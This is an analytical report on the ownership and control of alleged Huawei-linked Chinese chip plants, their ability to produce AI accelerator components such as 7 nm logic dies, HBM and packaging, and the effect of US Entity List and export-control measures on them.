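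PXW has the clearest personal link to Huawei, because a former Huawei executive founded it. The House committee wrote that former Huawei executives also run SwaySure, but its known leaders in 2022, Liu and Sakamoto, had backgrounds at TSMC and Elpida. The committee may have meant other managers, or SwaySure may have changed its leadership since. SiEn's founder, Zhang Rujing, also co-founded SMIC.

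Hiring former Huawei employees is weak evidence that Huawei controls a plant. Huawei is based in Shenzhen and has about 207,000 staff, more than half of them in research and development, so a new chip company in the city would find it hard to avoid hiring people who had worked there. Evidence that managers were still on Huawei's payroll, or that Huawei could call them back, would be much stronger, but nobody has published any for any of the plants.

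### Engineers on loan

Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, from around the end of 2024, gives the most detailed account of what Huawei does inside other companies' plants. Several industry managers told the newspaper that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and KLA, and sent them to support its production partners across China. These engineers attend the chipmakers' technical meetings as consultants and help clear bottlenecks in development and production.

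SiEn had hosted such a task force for about two years. During that time it built two more plants and began test production of 14 nm chips, which are far more advanced than its earlier products. Nikkei Asia's sources said Huawei's "strategic support" was instrumental in SwaySure's fast progress, but the article does not mention a task force there. Huawei, SiEn and SwaySure did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

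If the account is right, Huawei has a great deal of influence over SiEn. Engineers who solve a fab's hardest problems know its recipes, yields and plans, and a plant that relied on them would be reluctant to annoy the company that sent them. But consulting does not give Huawei the power to appoint a director, sell the building or turn away other customers. Nikkei Asia described these firms as Huawei's partners and suppliers.

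Huawei gave the same kind of help to SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company in Jiangyin, where HiSilicon sent an "elite task force". Nikkei Asia did not suggest that Huawei owns SJ. Huawei thus lends engineers to suppliers in general, and a task force at SiEn does not by itself show that SiEn is a subsidiary.

Staff also move in the other direction. Kharon, which sells sanctions compliance data, found a 2021 job advertisement by Triductor, a listed Chinese chip designer, for a team of about 300 embedded at "a leading domestic IC design company". Triductor's older advertisements named HiSilicon. Large groups of engineers in Chinese chipmaking can therefore work inside a partner's organisation while the two firms remain legally separate.

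Shared suppliers and joint research are weak evidence of Huawei's involvement in SwaySure. Tsai and Li reported that one SwaySure fab uses only Chinese tools from SiCarrier, which they call Huawei-backed. But SZMII wrote in its 2021 report that it set up SiCarrier. If the same city investor founded SiCarrier and owned the plant, the plant would have a good reason to buy SiCarrier's tools even if Huawei had no part in either company. As for joint research, one of the two Baidu posts that the House committee cited has a title about a memory patent by "HW" and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Even if "HW" is Huawei, the title does not mention SwaySure.

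### Huawei as a customer

SwaySure reportedly supplies memory to Huawei, but nobody has published what share of its output, or of any other plant's in the group, goes to Huawei. SZMII presented PXW as a foundry for the region's growing demand, which implies several customers, but it didn't name any.

Kharon's research on suppliers shows how much a large customer can matter. Kharon identified six Chinese makers of chip components that took money from Huawei, usually through its venture fund Hubble, strengthened their ties to the company and sought a stock-market listing in Shanghai without naming their biggest customer. One of them, MaxOne, makes the probe cards that testers use to check chips before packaging. For three years running, more than a third of its sales went to an unnamed "Company B", which Kharon thinks is HiSilicon. An unnamed "Company A" accounted for 53% of Triductor's sales.

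These six firms have their own shareholders and managers, although Huawei has or had a stake in them and some have a Huawei executive on the board. Losing Huawei's orders would still hurt some of them badly. A fab is more vulnerable to losing orders because its machines cost a lot whether or not they are in use. If Huawei bought most of PXW's wafers, it could probably dictate, even without owning any shares, what PXW made.

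### Why the records are thin

Control is hard to trace partly because of the way Chinese cities invest. The city held PXW's shares through three bodies, SASAC, SZMII and Shenchao, and any of them could have sold or transferred a stake. SZMII also managed six investment funds by the end of 2022. Such funds are often limited partnerships, in which one partner makes the decisions and the others only contribute money. For example, a city could put up 99% of a fund that buys a fab, while a private firm puts up 1% and acts as the managing partner. The city would look like the controller in a table of shareholdings, but the private firm would cast the fund's votes. There is no sign that Huawei has used this arrangement at the Shenzhen plants, but a list of shareholders would not reveal it.

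Foreigners have also lost access to some records. Commercial databases such as Qichacha, the source of the SwaySure ownership data, republish the official company register, but Chinese data providers have since restricted what users abroad can see. Hmaidi adds that China's anti-espionage law makes it harder to do market research and check business partners. An analyst in China who investigated who controls a blacklisted fab might face a real risk.

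US export controls created demand for information about these plants, but they have also led companies to disclose less. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip supply chains at Georgetown University, told Kharon that the most obvious reason is that Huawei's partners don't want to end up on the Entity List. He also thought that worse relations with the United States, and perhaps orders from state agencies, played a part. American Affairs, a US policy journal, similarly warned that American pressure would drive Chinese chip developers into hiding and make their progress harder to assess.

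Patient researchers can still learn a good deal from public documents. The regulator's website carried SZMII's annual reports, and even their omissions are informative. Kharon used prospectuses, board appointments and old job advertisements, some of which mentioned sales to HiSilicon to attract applicants. Prospectuses can also reveal a supplier's other customers. MaxOne withheld the name of its largest customer but named the next two, and SJ Semiconductor, under its Chinese name Shenghejing Micro, accounted for 22% of its sales. A company that sells tools or materials to PXW or SwaySure might have to make similar disclosures before a listing.

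Sanctions databases help identify the different names a company uses. OpenSanctions' *SwaySure Technology Co., Ltd*, an entry in a public database of sanctioned and watched companies, lists four other versions of the firm's name. It also lists addresses in two districts of Shenzhen, one of them on three upper floors of an office building. The fields for the company's legal form and status are empty.

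### Subsidiary, client or team member

The trade group and many press reports treat the plants as a hidden network of Huawei subsidiaries. The evidence for this view is PXW's founder, talk among insiders, and accounts that suggest SZMII owns plants it does not control. An executive also told Nikkei Asia that companies blacklisted by Washington often reappear under new names. But no published document shows Huawei holding any shares or votes in the plants, and it is unclear why Shenzhen would spend billions on them and then hand them over. The city might do so for the jobs, tax revenue and chips, and to keep Huawei's name off the paperwork.

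Another reading is that the plants are mostly products of Shenzhen's industrial policy, as the companies claim, with Huawei as the main customer and adviser. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, self-sufficiency in chips became a top national security priority for Beijing from 2018. Many leading Chinese companies then set out to replace American suppliers. SZMII's 2021 report listed breaking the American and Western "stranglehold" on technology as a goal. Shenzhen therefore had enough reason to build fabs even without a request from Huawei.

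But this account does not explain PXW well. SZMII usually invests alongside a named company that already knows the business, such as SMIC for the Shenzhen foundry and TankeBlue, a silicon carbide maker, for the materials venture. It named no such partner for PXW. PXW registered in June 2021 and could not have learned to run a foundry by itself, so someone must have supplied the know-how. Huawei is the obvious candidate, since it had just lost its foreign foundries and was looking for others.

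Hmaidi offers a third view, in which Huawei coordinates other firms and joins their work together, whether or not it owns them. A University of California institute and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin published her study in April 2024, though the House committee dated it August 2024 when citing it. She writes that Beijing organises important industries into "national teams" under a large company, and that Huawei is the "team lead" for chips. She compares the result with Samsung, but writes that Huawei is drawing the supply chain into "Huawei-owned companies, or a tight network of other Chinese companies".

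Who owns the plants remains unclear, and Hmaidi admits that outsiders do not know who plays which role. Her study does little to settle the question, because its information about the plants comes from the same 2023 press reports, including those by Bloomberg, heise online and Tom's Hardware. It is more useful for explaining how Huawei could lead firms it does not own. In 2026, MERICS's industry overview, *Semiconductors*, still called Huawei the "central force" in the state's chip effort, "alongside other companies".

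SZMII's own plans for power chips have something in common with this idea. It wanted a "virtual IDM". An integrated device manufacturer (IDM), such as Intel or Samsung, designs and makes its own chips. In a virtual IDM, separate companies would handle the different steps but work as one. SZMII's diagram puts "HiSilicon and other local design forces" at the design stage, SiCarrier at the equipment stage, and the power-chip maker SZMII had bought at the manufacturing stage. This is the only role for a Huawei company in the two annual reports, and it concerns power chips, so it proves nothing about PXW or SwaySure. But it shows that Shenzhen's investor was planning in 2021 for separate firms, including Huawei's, to operate as a single chipmaker.

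The evidence best fits a mix of relationships with Huawei that differ by plant. PXW looks closest to a Huawei subsidiary, because of its founder and the missing partner. SiEn looks more like a client because it is in another city, was founded by an SMIC veteran, and had products before the task force came. SwaySure is somewhere between the two. Too little is known about Pengxinxu, Pengjin and the Dongguan site to place them.

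Better records could show which reading is right. A full history of each plant's shareholders, with the dates of any transfers, would show who took over from SZMII, if anyone did. A voting agreement in Huawei's favour would come close to proving that a plant is a Huawei subsidiary. It would also help to know who pays the engineers, who owns the process recipes, and whether Huawei has promised to buy a fixed share of the wafers. Most of these records are private, and a state that wanted to hide Huawei's role would have good reason to keep them private.

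Outsiders may learn more about who controls a plant from what it does when Huawei and the city want different things than from who owns its shares. PXW would be hard to call a Huawei plant if it made chips for a rival phone maker while Huawei was short of capacity. If it turned such customers away and ran at a loss between Huawei's orders, the city's shareholding would be weak evidence that the city controlled it.

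## Could these plants make AI accelerators?

These plants matter to a compute cap only if they can make some part of an AI accelerator, regardless of who controls them. An Ascend chip needs a logic die made at about 7 nm, HBM and advanced packaging. The 2023 reports described plants for much less advanced chips: ordinary memory, image sensors, power chips and logic at 28 nm or older nodes.

The logic die would require the biggest change. SMIC has shown that a Chinese foundry can reach 7 nm without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, but to do the same, a 28 nm plant would need more exposures per wafer, new tools, a different kind of transistor and a long period of trial production.

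### How a 28 nm plant gets to 7 nm

A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure follows from a simple formula:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and the water between lens and wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The smallest half-pitch is therefore about 36 nm, so the lines must be at least about 72 nm apart.

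The densest wiring in a 28 nm chip has lines roughly 90 nm apart, which one exposure can print. In a 7 nm chip the lines are roughly 40 nm apart and need more than one exposure. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that EUV machines need fewer steps because their light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm.

Without EUV, the plant has to build each dense layer in several passes. It can print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, and then print the rest in the gaps. The second pattern must land within a few nanometres of its intended position. Each extra pass adds to the misplacement, called overlay error, and reduces the number of working chips.

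A second technique avoids much of the alignment problem. The plant prints widely spaced lines once, coats them with a thin film, and etches away everything but the film on the sides of each line. Each printed line leaves two thinner ones, and repeating the process leaves four. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, claims to have used the fourfold version to reach a half-pitch of 11.95 nm in part of its newest memory chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. The printed lines then need a half-pitch of only 47.8 nm, which an immersion scanner can easily print. The plant still needs extra exposures to cut the lines to length, but much of the work moves from the scanner to the deposition and etching tools.

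The transistor, which lies flat in the silicon at 28 nm, also changes shape. From about 14 nm down, the current runs through a thin upright fin, and the gate that switches it wraps around three sides of the fin. The plant's engineers have to learn to etch millions of fins to the same width, grow crystal on them and lay down films a few atoms thick. Once they can do this at 14 nm, they know much of what they need to make 7 nm transistors. The rest of the move from 14 nm to 7 nm is mostly denser patterning.

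A 28 nm plant already has most of the types of equipment it would need. The table shows what it would have to add. The last column gives the share of each kind of tool that Chinese fabs buy from Chinese makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*, published in May 2026. Chinese toolmakers have gained share mostly at mature nodes, so their shares for 7 nm work are probably lower.

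| Equipment | Already in a 28 nm logic plant | What 7 nm adds | Chinese-made share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Immersion scanners for the densest layers, older scanners for the rest | More immersion exposures per wafer, with tighter alignment | Below 5% |
| Etching | General-purpose etchers | Tools that cut narrow fins and films without damaging the layer below | 50–60% |
| Thin-film deposition | Tools for ordinary films | Atomic-layer deposition and crystal growth on fins | 20–30% |
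| Resist stripping | Yes | More of the same | Over 80% |
| Measurement and inspection | Yes | Finer overlay and defect measurement | Not given |

A leading-edge line typically takes 18 to 24 months after installation to qualify a new etching or deposition tool. Gerald Yin, the head of AMEC, China's leading maker of etching tools, said on Chinese television that even new systems from the world's largest suppliers need two to three years of tuning when they first go into leading fabs. A plant that copies a proven process on proven tools can go faster, so the experience Huawei's engineers gained at TSMC and Intel matters.

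After that the plant has to raise its yield, which is slow because a wafer takes about three months to pass through a 7 nm line. Larger chips also have lower yields. In the simplest model, the share of chips that work is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.5, a 1 cm² phone processor has a yield of 61%, but a 6 cm² accelerator die has a yield of only 5%. If the plant cuts D to 0.1, the phone processor's yield rises to 90% and the accelerator's to 55%. Designers can make some defective accelerators usable by switching off faulty sections, but a plant that makes decent phone chips may still be poor at making accelerators.

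SMIC's yields at 7 nm have remained weak, according to analysts cited in Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency*. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of the phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei on its latest 7 nm-class process. The chip packs its transistors more densely than before but is still much less efficient than foreign rivals. SMIC reached this point with Dutch immersion scanners and years of practice, so a newcomer would probably start from a worse position.

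### Huali's conversion

The best-documented attempt to follow SMIC is at Huali Microelectronics' Fab 6 in Shanghai, which was not on the trade group's list. Huali is the contract chipmaking arm of Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker. According to the company's website, Fab 6 makes 22 and 28 nm logic chips. In March 2026 four unnamed people told Reuters that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process there, and three of them said that Huawei was collaborating on it. Two said the planned initial capacity was a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, with more to follow.

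Huali began researching the process in 2025, so the plan allowed between one and two years to go from first research to a small production line. That is quick, given how long it takes to qualify even one type of tool. But Huali had a head start, since it already ran a 28 nm line and Huawei had worked through the same problems with SMIC. Huali also had funding on the way, as its sister company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, announced in December 2025 that it would buy a controlling stake in Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) for upgrades and research.

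Huali appears to intend the line for accelerators, because its first reported user is Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors that has been on the US blacklist since 2023. According to one of the sources, Biren was using the line to make a physical prototype of a design.

Within weeks, Washington ordered American toolmakers to stop some shipments to two Hua Hong sites, according to Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), a Reuters report. The sites were Fab 6 and a plant called 8a, which does not appear on the company's website and which sources believed was under construction. According to the same report, Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. The halt could delay the line, though Hua Hong may be able to find substitute tools from other countries or from Chinese suppliers.

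Hua Hong then appeared in July among the first customers for Chinese-made immersion scanners. None of this shows whether Fab 6 is on schedule. By late November, no public report had confirmed that it was making 7 nm chips in quantity.

This case is relevant to the hidden plants because Huali began the conversion inside a working 28 nm fab. Anyone relying on the company's description would still have thought Fab 6 was a mature-node plant. American officials evidently had other information, but Newsmax noted that it can be hard to establish which factories produce advanced chips.

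### How far the Huawei-linked plants have come

Of the plants in the alleged network that do not carry Huawei's name, SiEn in Qingdao seems to have gone furthest. Nikkei Asia reported that by the end of 2024 it was aiming to move from 14 nm test production to 7 nm. If that is right, SiEn had already started on the new kind of transistor, probably the largest single step for a mature plant.

However, test production does not mean that a plant can deliver chips, because it can run test wafers for years with few working chips on them. After it was added to the Entity List in December 2024, SiEn would also have had to rely on the American tools it already owned or on tools from elsewhere. There is no good public evidence of what happened next. If SiEn kept to Huali's timetable, it could have a 7 nm line by now, but Huali was a much more established foundry when it started.

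SiEn's founder, Zhang Rujing (known in English as Richard Chang), appeared on television with Yin in May 2026 and urged Chinese fabs to try Chinese tools on their working lines, beginning with batches of up to 100 wafers. His public appeal suggests that the fabs were not eager to do so.

Huawei's own plant in Guanlan, Shenzhen, is the only one in the group that Huawei reportedly built for 7 nm from the start. The plant was planned to rely on unproven Chinese tools, which is the main reason to doubt that it was in full operation by late 2026. The July reports list SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, but not Huawei, as recipients of the first Chinese immersion scanners. Huawei has reportedly tested a Chinese scanner on its own lines, but such testing may involve very few wafers. For higher volumes the plant would probably need Dutch machines, and nobody has published how many it has.

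PXW and Pengxinxu are further behind. No account that names either plant mentions a process there newer than 28 nm. In 2025, DIGITIMES likewise described part of the Huawei-linked effort as a push into mature processes. A 28 nm line at either plant would have some immersion scanners, so conversion is physically possible. But both plants would first have to switch to a different type of transistor, and there is no report of either one trying.

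Wccftech's count of at least five 7 nm plants therefore looks even more doubtful. Even if Huawei's plant, SiEn, PXW and Pengxinxu had all reached 7 nm, there would still be only four. Pengjin makes power chips, whose features are large enough to make with older scanners, so its equipment would be of little use for 7 nm chips. The other named plants make memory or tools.

None of the reports gives the number of immersion scanners at any of these plants. This is the most useful missing number because it would show which plants could attempt 7 nm and roughly how many wafers they could process.

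### SiCarrier and the home-made tools

SiCarrier, the Shenzhen toolmaker, could help plants convert without American equipment. The city founded it through SZMII, but its present ownership is as unclear as that of PXW and SwaySure. Reuters calls it "Huawei-backed", which may be true even if Huawei owns no shares, since backing can also mean engineers and orders. It has been on the Entity List since December 2024.

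The evidence that SiCarrier's machines work in real plants comes from two claims. One of Reuters' sources said that SiCarrier tested its equipment at a facility in Shenzhen in 2025 and that it was among the domestic suppliers supporting Huali's 7 nm research. Tsai and Li reported that one SwaySure fab uses only Chinese tools from SiCarrier.

Both claims are weaker evidence than they seem. Reuters also wrote that it could not determine which major equipment suppliers were involved at Huali, so the mention of SiCarrier there comes from one person. SwaySure's line was still under construction in November 2026, so it is not yet evidence that SiCarrier's tools hold up in volume production. Neither account includes defect rates, throughput or the share of time the machines run, which a fab would want to see. SiCarrier did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The safest reading is that SiCarrier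 makes tools good enough for development work, and no outsider has shown that they can do more.

SiCarrier's customers would still depend on other suppliers for scanners. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) reported that about five Chinese-made immersion scanners were due in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By comparison, ASML delivered 131 immersion systems in 2025.

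Even the name of the company that makes China's domestic DUV lithography machines is uncertain. Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026) names Shanghai Yuliangsheng, while James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, names Shanghai Aishengna. According to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, the original report by the US technology site The Information did not name the manufacturer, but its sources said that development teams from several companies, including Yuliangsheng, had taken part. Hartware may therefore have mistaken a contributor for the maker.

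Most of the information needed to judge the machine's quality is also missing. Hartware lists its resolution, throughput, overlay accuracy and long-term stability as unknown. The News International's *China reaches major milestone as domestic DUV chip tools enter mass production* relays claims that the machine lags on performance and reliability and needs further testing. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025. Some critical parts of the new machines still come from Japan.

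The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in June 2026 that China would make immersion scanners at commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still prove right, because five machines that still need testing are not commercial scale. Some commentators nevertheless took the news as a refutation, including ChinaTechNews in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The programme does have a strong organiser in Huawei, which Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, describes as backing the key lithography suppliers and connecting them with chipmakers such as SMIC.

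Immersion scanners are important for checking a compute cap by counting tools, because they are large, expensive and made by very few companies. As long as China imports all of them, the exporters' sales records set a ceiling on the number of 7 nm wafers that Chinese plants could make in total, including at undeclared plants. Inspectors could compare the scanners they found in declared plants with the scanners that foreign makers had sold, and ask where the others were.

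Chinese-made scanners do not appear in those foreign records. If the plans hold, about 25 will exist by the end of 2027, which would raise the ceiling only a little, especially if the machines are slow. The ceiling would be much less useful once output reached a hundred a year. For etching and deposition tools, the method has already failed, since Chinese fabs now buy about 35% of their equipment domestically, up from about 25% a year earlier. Where foreign records don't cover the tools, inspectors would depend on Chinese toolmakers to report their own sales, and SiCarrier's history gives little reason to think outsiders could easily check those reports.

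Imported chemicals might remain a useful cross-check for longer. According to James, Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the light-sensitive resist that immersion scanners need. Each additional exposure uses more resist.

### The memory problem

HBM may be a tighter limit than logic. Each stack consists of DRAM dies on a base die, with thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. The maker has to thin each die, drill and fill the holes for the connections, and bond the layers without damaging any of them. Losses multiply with each layer, so if each layer of a twelve-layer stack goes on correctly 97% of the time, about 69% of the stacks work, compared with 28% if the rate is 90%.

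China's position is close to the second case. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a current generation, to several Chinese chip designers and aims for limited production by the end of the year. Its yield is about 20–30%, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK hynix, so CXMT would need to start roughly two to three and a half times as many stacks to get the same number of good ones. CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM.

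The smaller candidates have made less progress. XMC, a Wuhan foundry, has been building an HBM line since February 2024 but has no confirmed production. YMTC, which makes flash memory, is testing ordinary DRAM and is reportedly developing HBM.

SwaySure is the memory maker most relevant to the hidden plants. At the end of 2024, Nikkei Asia's sources compared its technology with that of Nanya, an established Taiwanese DRAM maker, and said SwaySure was exploring HBM. The 2026 rumour of a huge joint plant with Huawei led to suggestions that the plant would make HBM. But Tom's Hardware reported in November that SwaySure was still building its first line, at 28 nm.

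The 28 nm label is misleading here because for DRAM it refers roughly to the half-pitch of the memory cells, unlike at a logic foundry. CXMT makes its HBM3 samples at about 16 nm. Jim Handy, an analyst at Objective Analysis, told Network World (*Huawei eying possible DRAM market entry*) that a 28 nm process ought to make 8-gigabit chips with a reasonable yield, but that he doubted it could make HBM.

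A simple calculation supports him. The Atlas 350 card, which Huawei launched in March 2026, uses an Ascend 950PR with 112 GB of HBM. An 8-gigabit die holds one gigabyte, so each accelerator would need 112 of them, or fourteen stacks of eight, and that many stacks would not fit beside the processor. In practice the dies would hold less than 8 gigabits, because the vertical connections take up space.

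SK hynix made its first HBM on a 29 nm process, so it is too strong to say that a 28 nm process cannot make HBM. But each of those early stacks held one gigabyte and moved 128 gigabytes a second. SwaySure could perhaps make something similar, though it would be of little use for training large models.

A 28 nm DRAM plant could help less directly by making ordinary memory for the servers that house accelerators, or for Huawei's cars and phones, which would leave more of CXMT's capacity for HBM. Some chips that only run trained AI models use LPDDR5X, a fast kind of phone memory, instead of HBM, but CXMT makes LPDDR5X on much newer processes than SwaySure's.

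The same goes for Fujian Jinhua. It makes 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month of DDR4, an older type of memory, at 25 nm. About 90% goes to Huawei. That figure, the only one of its kind published for any plant on the trade group's list, rests on anonymous reporting, but if it is even roughly right, Jinhua depends on Huawei regardless of who owns its shares. Tom's Hardware lists Jinhua's ability to make HBM as unproven.

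Huawei is selling a card with 112 GB of HBM that it designed itself, but it does not disclose who makes the memory. The United States has barred exports of HBM to China since December 2024, and no Chinese company admits to making it in volume. The memory could come from CXMT's early production, from foreign dies that Huawei bought before the ban or obtained in spite of it, or from a line that nobody has reported. CXMT seems the likeliest source of any new dies, because it has already supplied Huawei with HBM3 samples, but Huawei could be using both CXMT and foreign dies. For a list of Chinese plants, the origin of this memory is a more pressing question than SwaySure's plans, because the memory is already in a product on sale.

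### Packaging

The last step, packaging, is easier. TSMC's standard method, CoWoS, connects the logic dies and HBM through an interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring. SJ Semiconductor in Jiangyin offered a workable alternative by the end of 2024, with a peak capacity of roughly a tenth of TSMC's, according to Nikkei Asia. That capacity is small for the world market but could be a lot for a country with little HBM to package. One executive told the newspaper that progress in packaging was easier than in advanced chip manufacturing.

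The mature plants could contribute to packaging without any conversion. The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the wiring in a 7 nm chip, and a 40 or 28 nm foundry has the tools to make it. PXW or Pengxinxu could therefore probably produce interposers while truthfully declaring themselves mature-node plants. No report suggests that either does.

Newer packaging methods may further blur the line between mature and advanced plants. Hybrid bonding joins two chips directly through tiny copper pads, without solder, so designers can stack chips with very dense connections. China's largest toolmakers are buying into the technique because stacking is one of the few ways left for Chinese firms to narrow the performance gap (Hsiao, 2026, *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*).

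Stacking would make a 14 nm plant like SiEn more useful for making AI accelerators. At 14 nm a designer needs roughly three times as much silicon as at 7 nm for the same number of transistors, and the chip uses more power. Antonia Hmaidi, the MERICS analyst, told Nikkei Asia that larger, less advanced chips can work for many applications if the user is willing to use more electricity, which China has in abundance, but that the approach is uneconomical. A government evading a treaty might not mind the cost, but it would need many more wafers and much more electricity, and both are harder to hide.

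### Which plant could make which part

The table lists the plants that could plausibly contribute, including some outside the alleged network. SMIC comes first because it is the only one with an established record of making 7 nm chips for Huawei.

| Plant | Latest reported status | Part it could make |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Producing 7 nm-class chips | Logic dies, now |
| Huali Fab 6 | 7 nm line planned for the end of 2026 | Logic dies, probably soon and in small numbers |
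| Huawei's plant, Guanlan | Built for 7 nm; output unknown | Logic dies, if its tools work |
| SiEn | 14 nm test production in late 2024 | Large, inefficient logic dies; 7 nm dies only if its plan succeeded |
| PXW, Pengxinxu | Mature logic | Interposers and supporting chips; logic dies only after a long conversion |
| Pengjin | Power chips | Chips that regulate an accelerator's power supply |
| CXMT | HBM samples, low yield | HBM, in limited numbers from about the end of 2026 |
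| SwaySure | 28 nm DRAM line under construction | Ordinary memory; modern HBM very unlikely |
| Fujian Jinhua | 25 nm DDR4 in production | Ordinary memory |
| SJ Semiconductor | Advanced packaging in production | Final assembly |

No plant in the table could produce a complete accelerator. The most capable plants belong to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which are large, well-known companies with public accounts and many foreign suppliers. If China wanted to make accelerators in secret today, it would get more from misreporting output at those companies than from using PXW or SwaySure. Within the alleged network, that could change only at SiEn and Huawei's own plant, and the evidence on both is too old or too thin to tell whether it already has.

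## How has the United States responded, and has it worked?

Equipment limits what SiEn and Huawei's own plant can make, and an advanced Chinese fab still needs many machines from American, Dutch or Japanese companies. The United States has mainly tried to cut the plants off by naming them on the Entity List. By December 2026, Congress was also close to passing a law that would keep certain machines out of China regardless of the buyer.

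### What a listing does

Exporters need a licence to supply a company on the Entity List, and for the Huawei-linked plants this applies even to ordinary spare parts. Each entry also sets out how officials will review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the exporter has an unusually good argument, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the 140 names it added in December 2024 to produce only about 200 extra applications a year, so it probably thought most suppliers would stop selling rather than apply. Getting off the list is harder than getting onto it, because all the agencies involved must agree to remove a company.

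Adding a company to the Entity List does not by itself restrict its purchases of most foreign-made machines. The foreign direct product rule, which stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, covers some of them. Since December 2024, a version of this rule has applied to companies marked "Footnote 5" on the list, a label officials give to companies that make advanced chips or might start to.

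McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that the US export rule covers a foreign tool if it contains any American content or a chip made with American equipment. Chris McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Nearly every modern tool contains a chip made with American equipment, so a toolmaker can hardly design around the rule. But the rule exempts goods from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

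If a company builds an etching machine of a controlled type in Malaysia, with a Taiwanese chip inside, it needs a US licence to sell the machine to SwaySure, because SwaySure has a Footnote 5 designation. If the company builds the same machine in Japan, the US rule does not apply, and only Japanese law can stop the sale.

### From PXW to the December 2024 rule

The United States added Pengxinwei (PXW) to the Entity List effective 16 December 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), about a year and a half after PXW registered as a company. International Trade Insights' *BIS adds 35 Chinese entities to Entity List* (2022), a law-firm summary, lists PXW as one of four companies that officials thought might pass goods on to other listed parties. The bureau did not name the party in PXW's case. On the same day, 21 Chinese AI chip firms received a harsher listing that included a foreign direct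 product rule, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*. PXW did not become subject to such a rule for another two years.

In its letter of 16 October 2024, the House Select Committee on the CCP argued from this precedent. PXW was on the list as a diversion risk, and the committee said SwaySure and Pengxinxu carried the same risk because they were its "sister" companies under the same city investor, SZMII. The shared investor is weak evidence, because SZMII also funds plenty of companies that nobody links to Huawei. The committee's argument about timing was better. The plants still depended heavily on American machines, and the committee feared that slow negotiations with allies were giving Huawei time to stockpile the machines.

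The 2 December 2024 rule listed all three companies in the letter and the toolmaker SiCarrier. It also applied Footnote 5 to PXW and Fujian Jinhua. The table gives the terms for each.

| Company | On the list since | Stated reason | Terms after December 2024 | Time from public naming as Huawei-linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | 2018 | No Huawei link in the 2024 rule | Footnote 5 | Listed years earlier |
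| PXW | December 2022 | Risk of diversion to a listed party | Footnote 5 | Listed 8 months before the trade group's briefing |
| Pengxinxu | December 2024 | Risk of helping Huawei make advanced chips | Footnote 5; denial presumed for key tools, other goods case by case | 15 months |
| SwaySure | December 2024 | Same as Pengxinxu | Same as Pengxinxu | 15 months |
| SiEn | December 2024 | Same as Pengxinxu | Footnote 5; denial presumed for everything | 15 months |
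| SiCarrier | December 2024 | Same as Pengxinxu | No Footnote 5; denial presumed for everything | No clear date of first naming |

The 15 months run from 22 August 2023, when Bloomberg reported the trade group's claims. In practice, foreign suppliers had about 17 months, because they did not have to comply with Footnote 5 until 31 December 2024, and goods already in transit on 2 January 2025 could arrive until the end of that month. The committee's letter probably did not cause the listings, because they came in a much larger package of chip controls that must have taken more than seven weeks to prepare.

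Officials treated SiEn more strictly than its two Shenzhen counterparts, which fits reports that it was the closest of the three to 7 nm. SwaySure's Footnote 5 designation is harder to explain. McGuire gives the US threshold for advanced DRAM as a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, and no public account puts SwaySure close to that. Either officials knew more about SwaySure's plans than outsiders do, or they were being cautious.

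The rule listed SiCarrier without Footnote 5, so this particular rule does not stop foreign firms from selling it components. McGuire says Chinese toolmakers have kept buying components from Japan and other allied countries. The rule has the same gap for Shanghai Yuliangsheng, one of the developers behind China's immersion scanners, which was also listed because of Huawei.

### Why a 50% test misses a city-owned plant

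An Entity List entry covers the company it names, so a subsidiary with its own registration can keep buying until officials list it too, unless the seller knows the goods will end up with a listed party. In September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to fix this with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any firm in which listed parties together own 50% or more. The plants in this table are invented, and SMIC appears because it is also on the Entity List.

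| Plant | Who owns it | Share held by listed parties | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Huawei 60%, city fund 40% | 60% | Yes |
| B | Huawei 30%, SMIC 25%, city fund 45% | 55% | Yes |
| C | Huawei 49%, city fund 51% | 49% | No |
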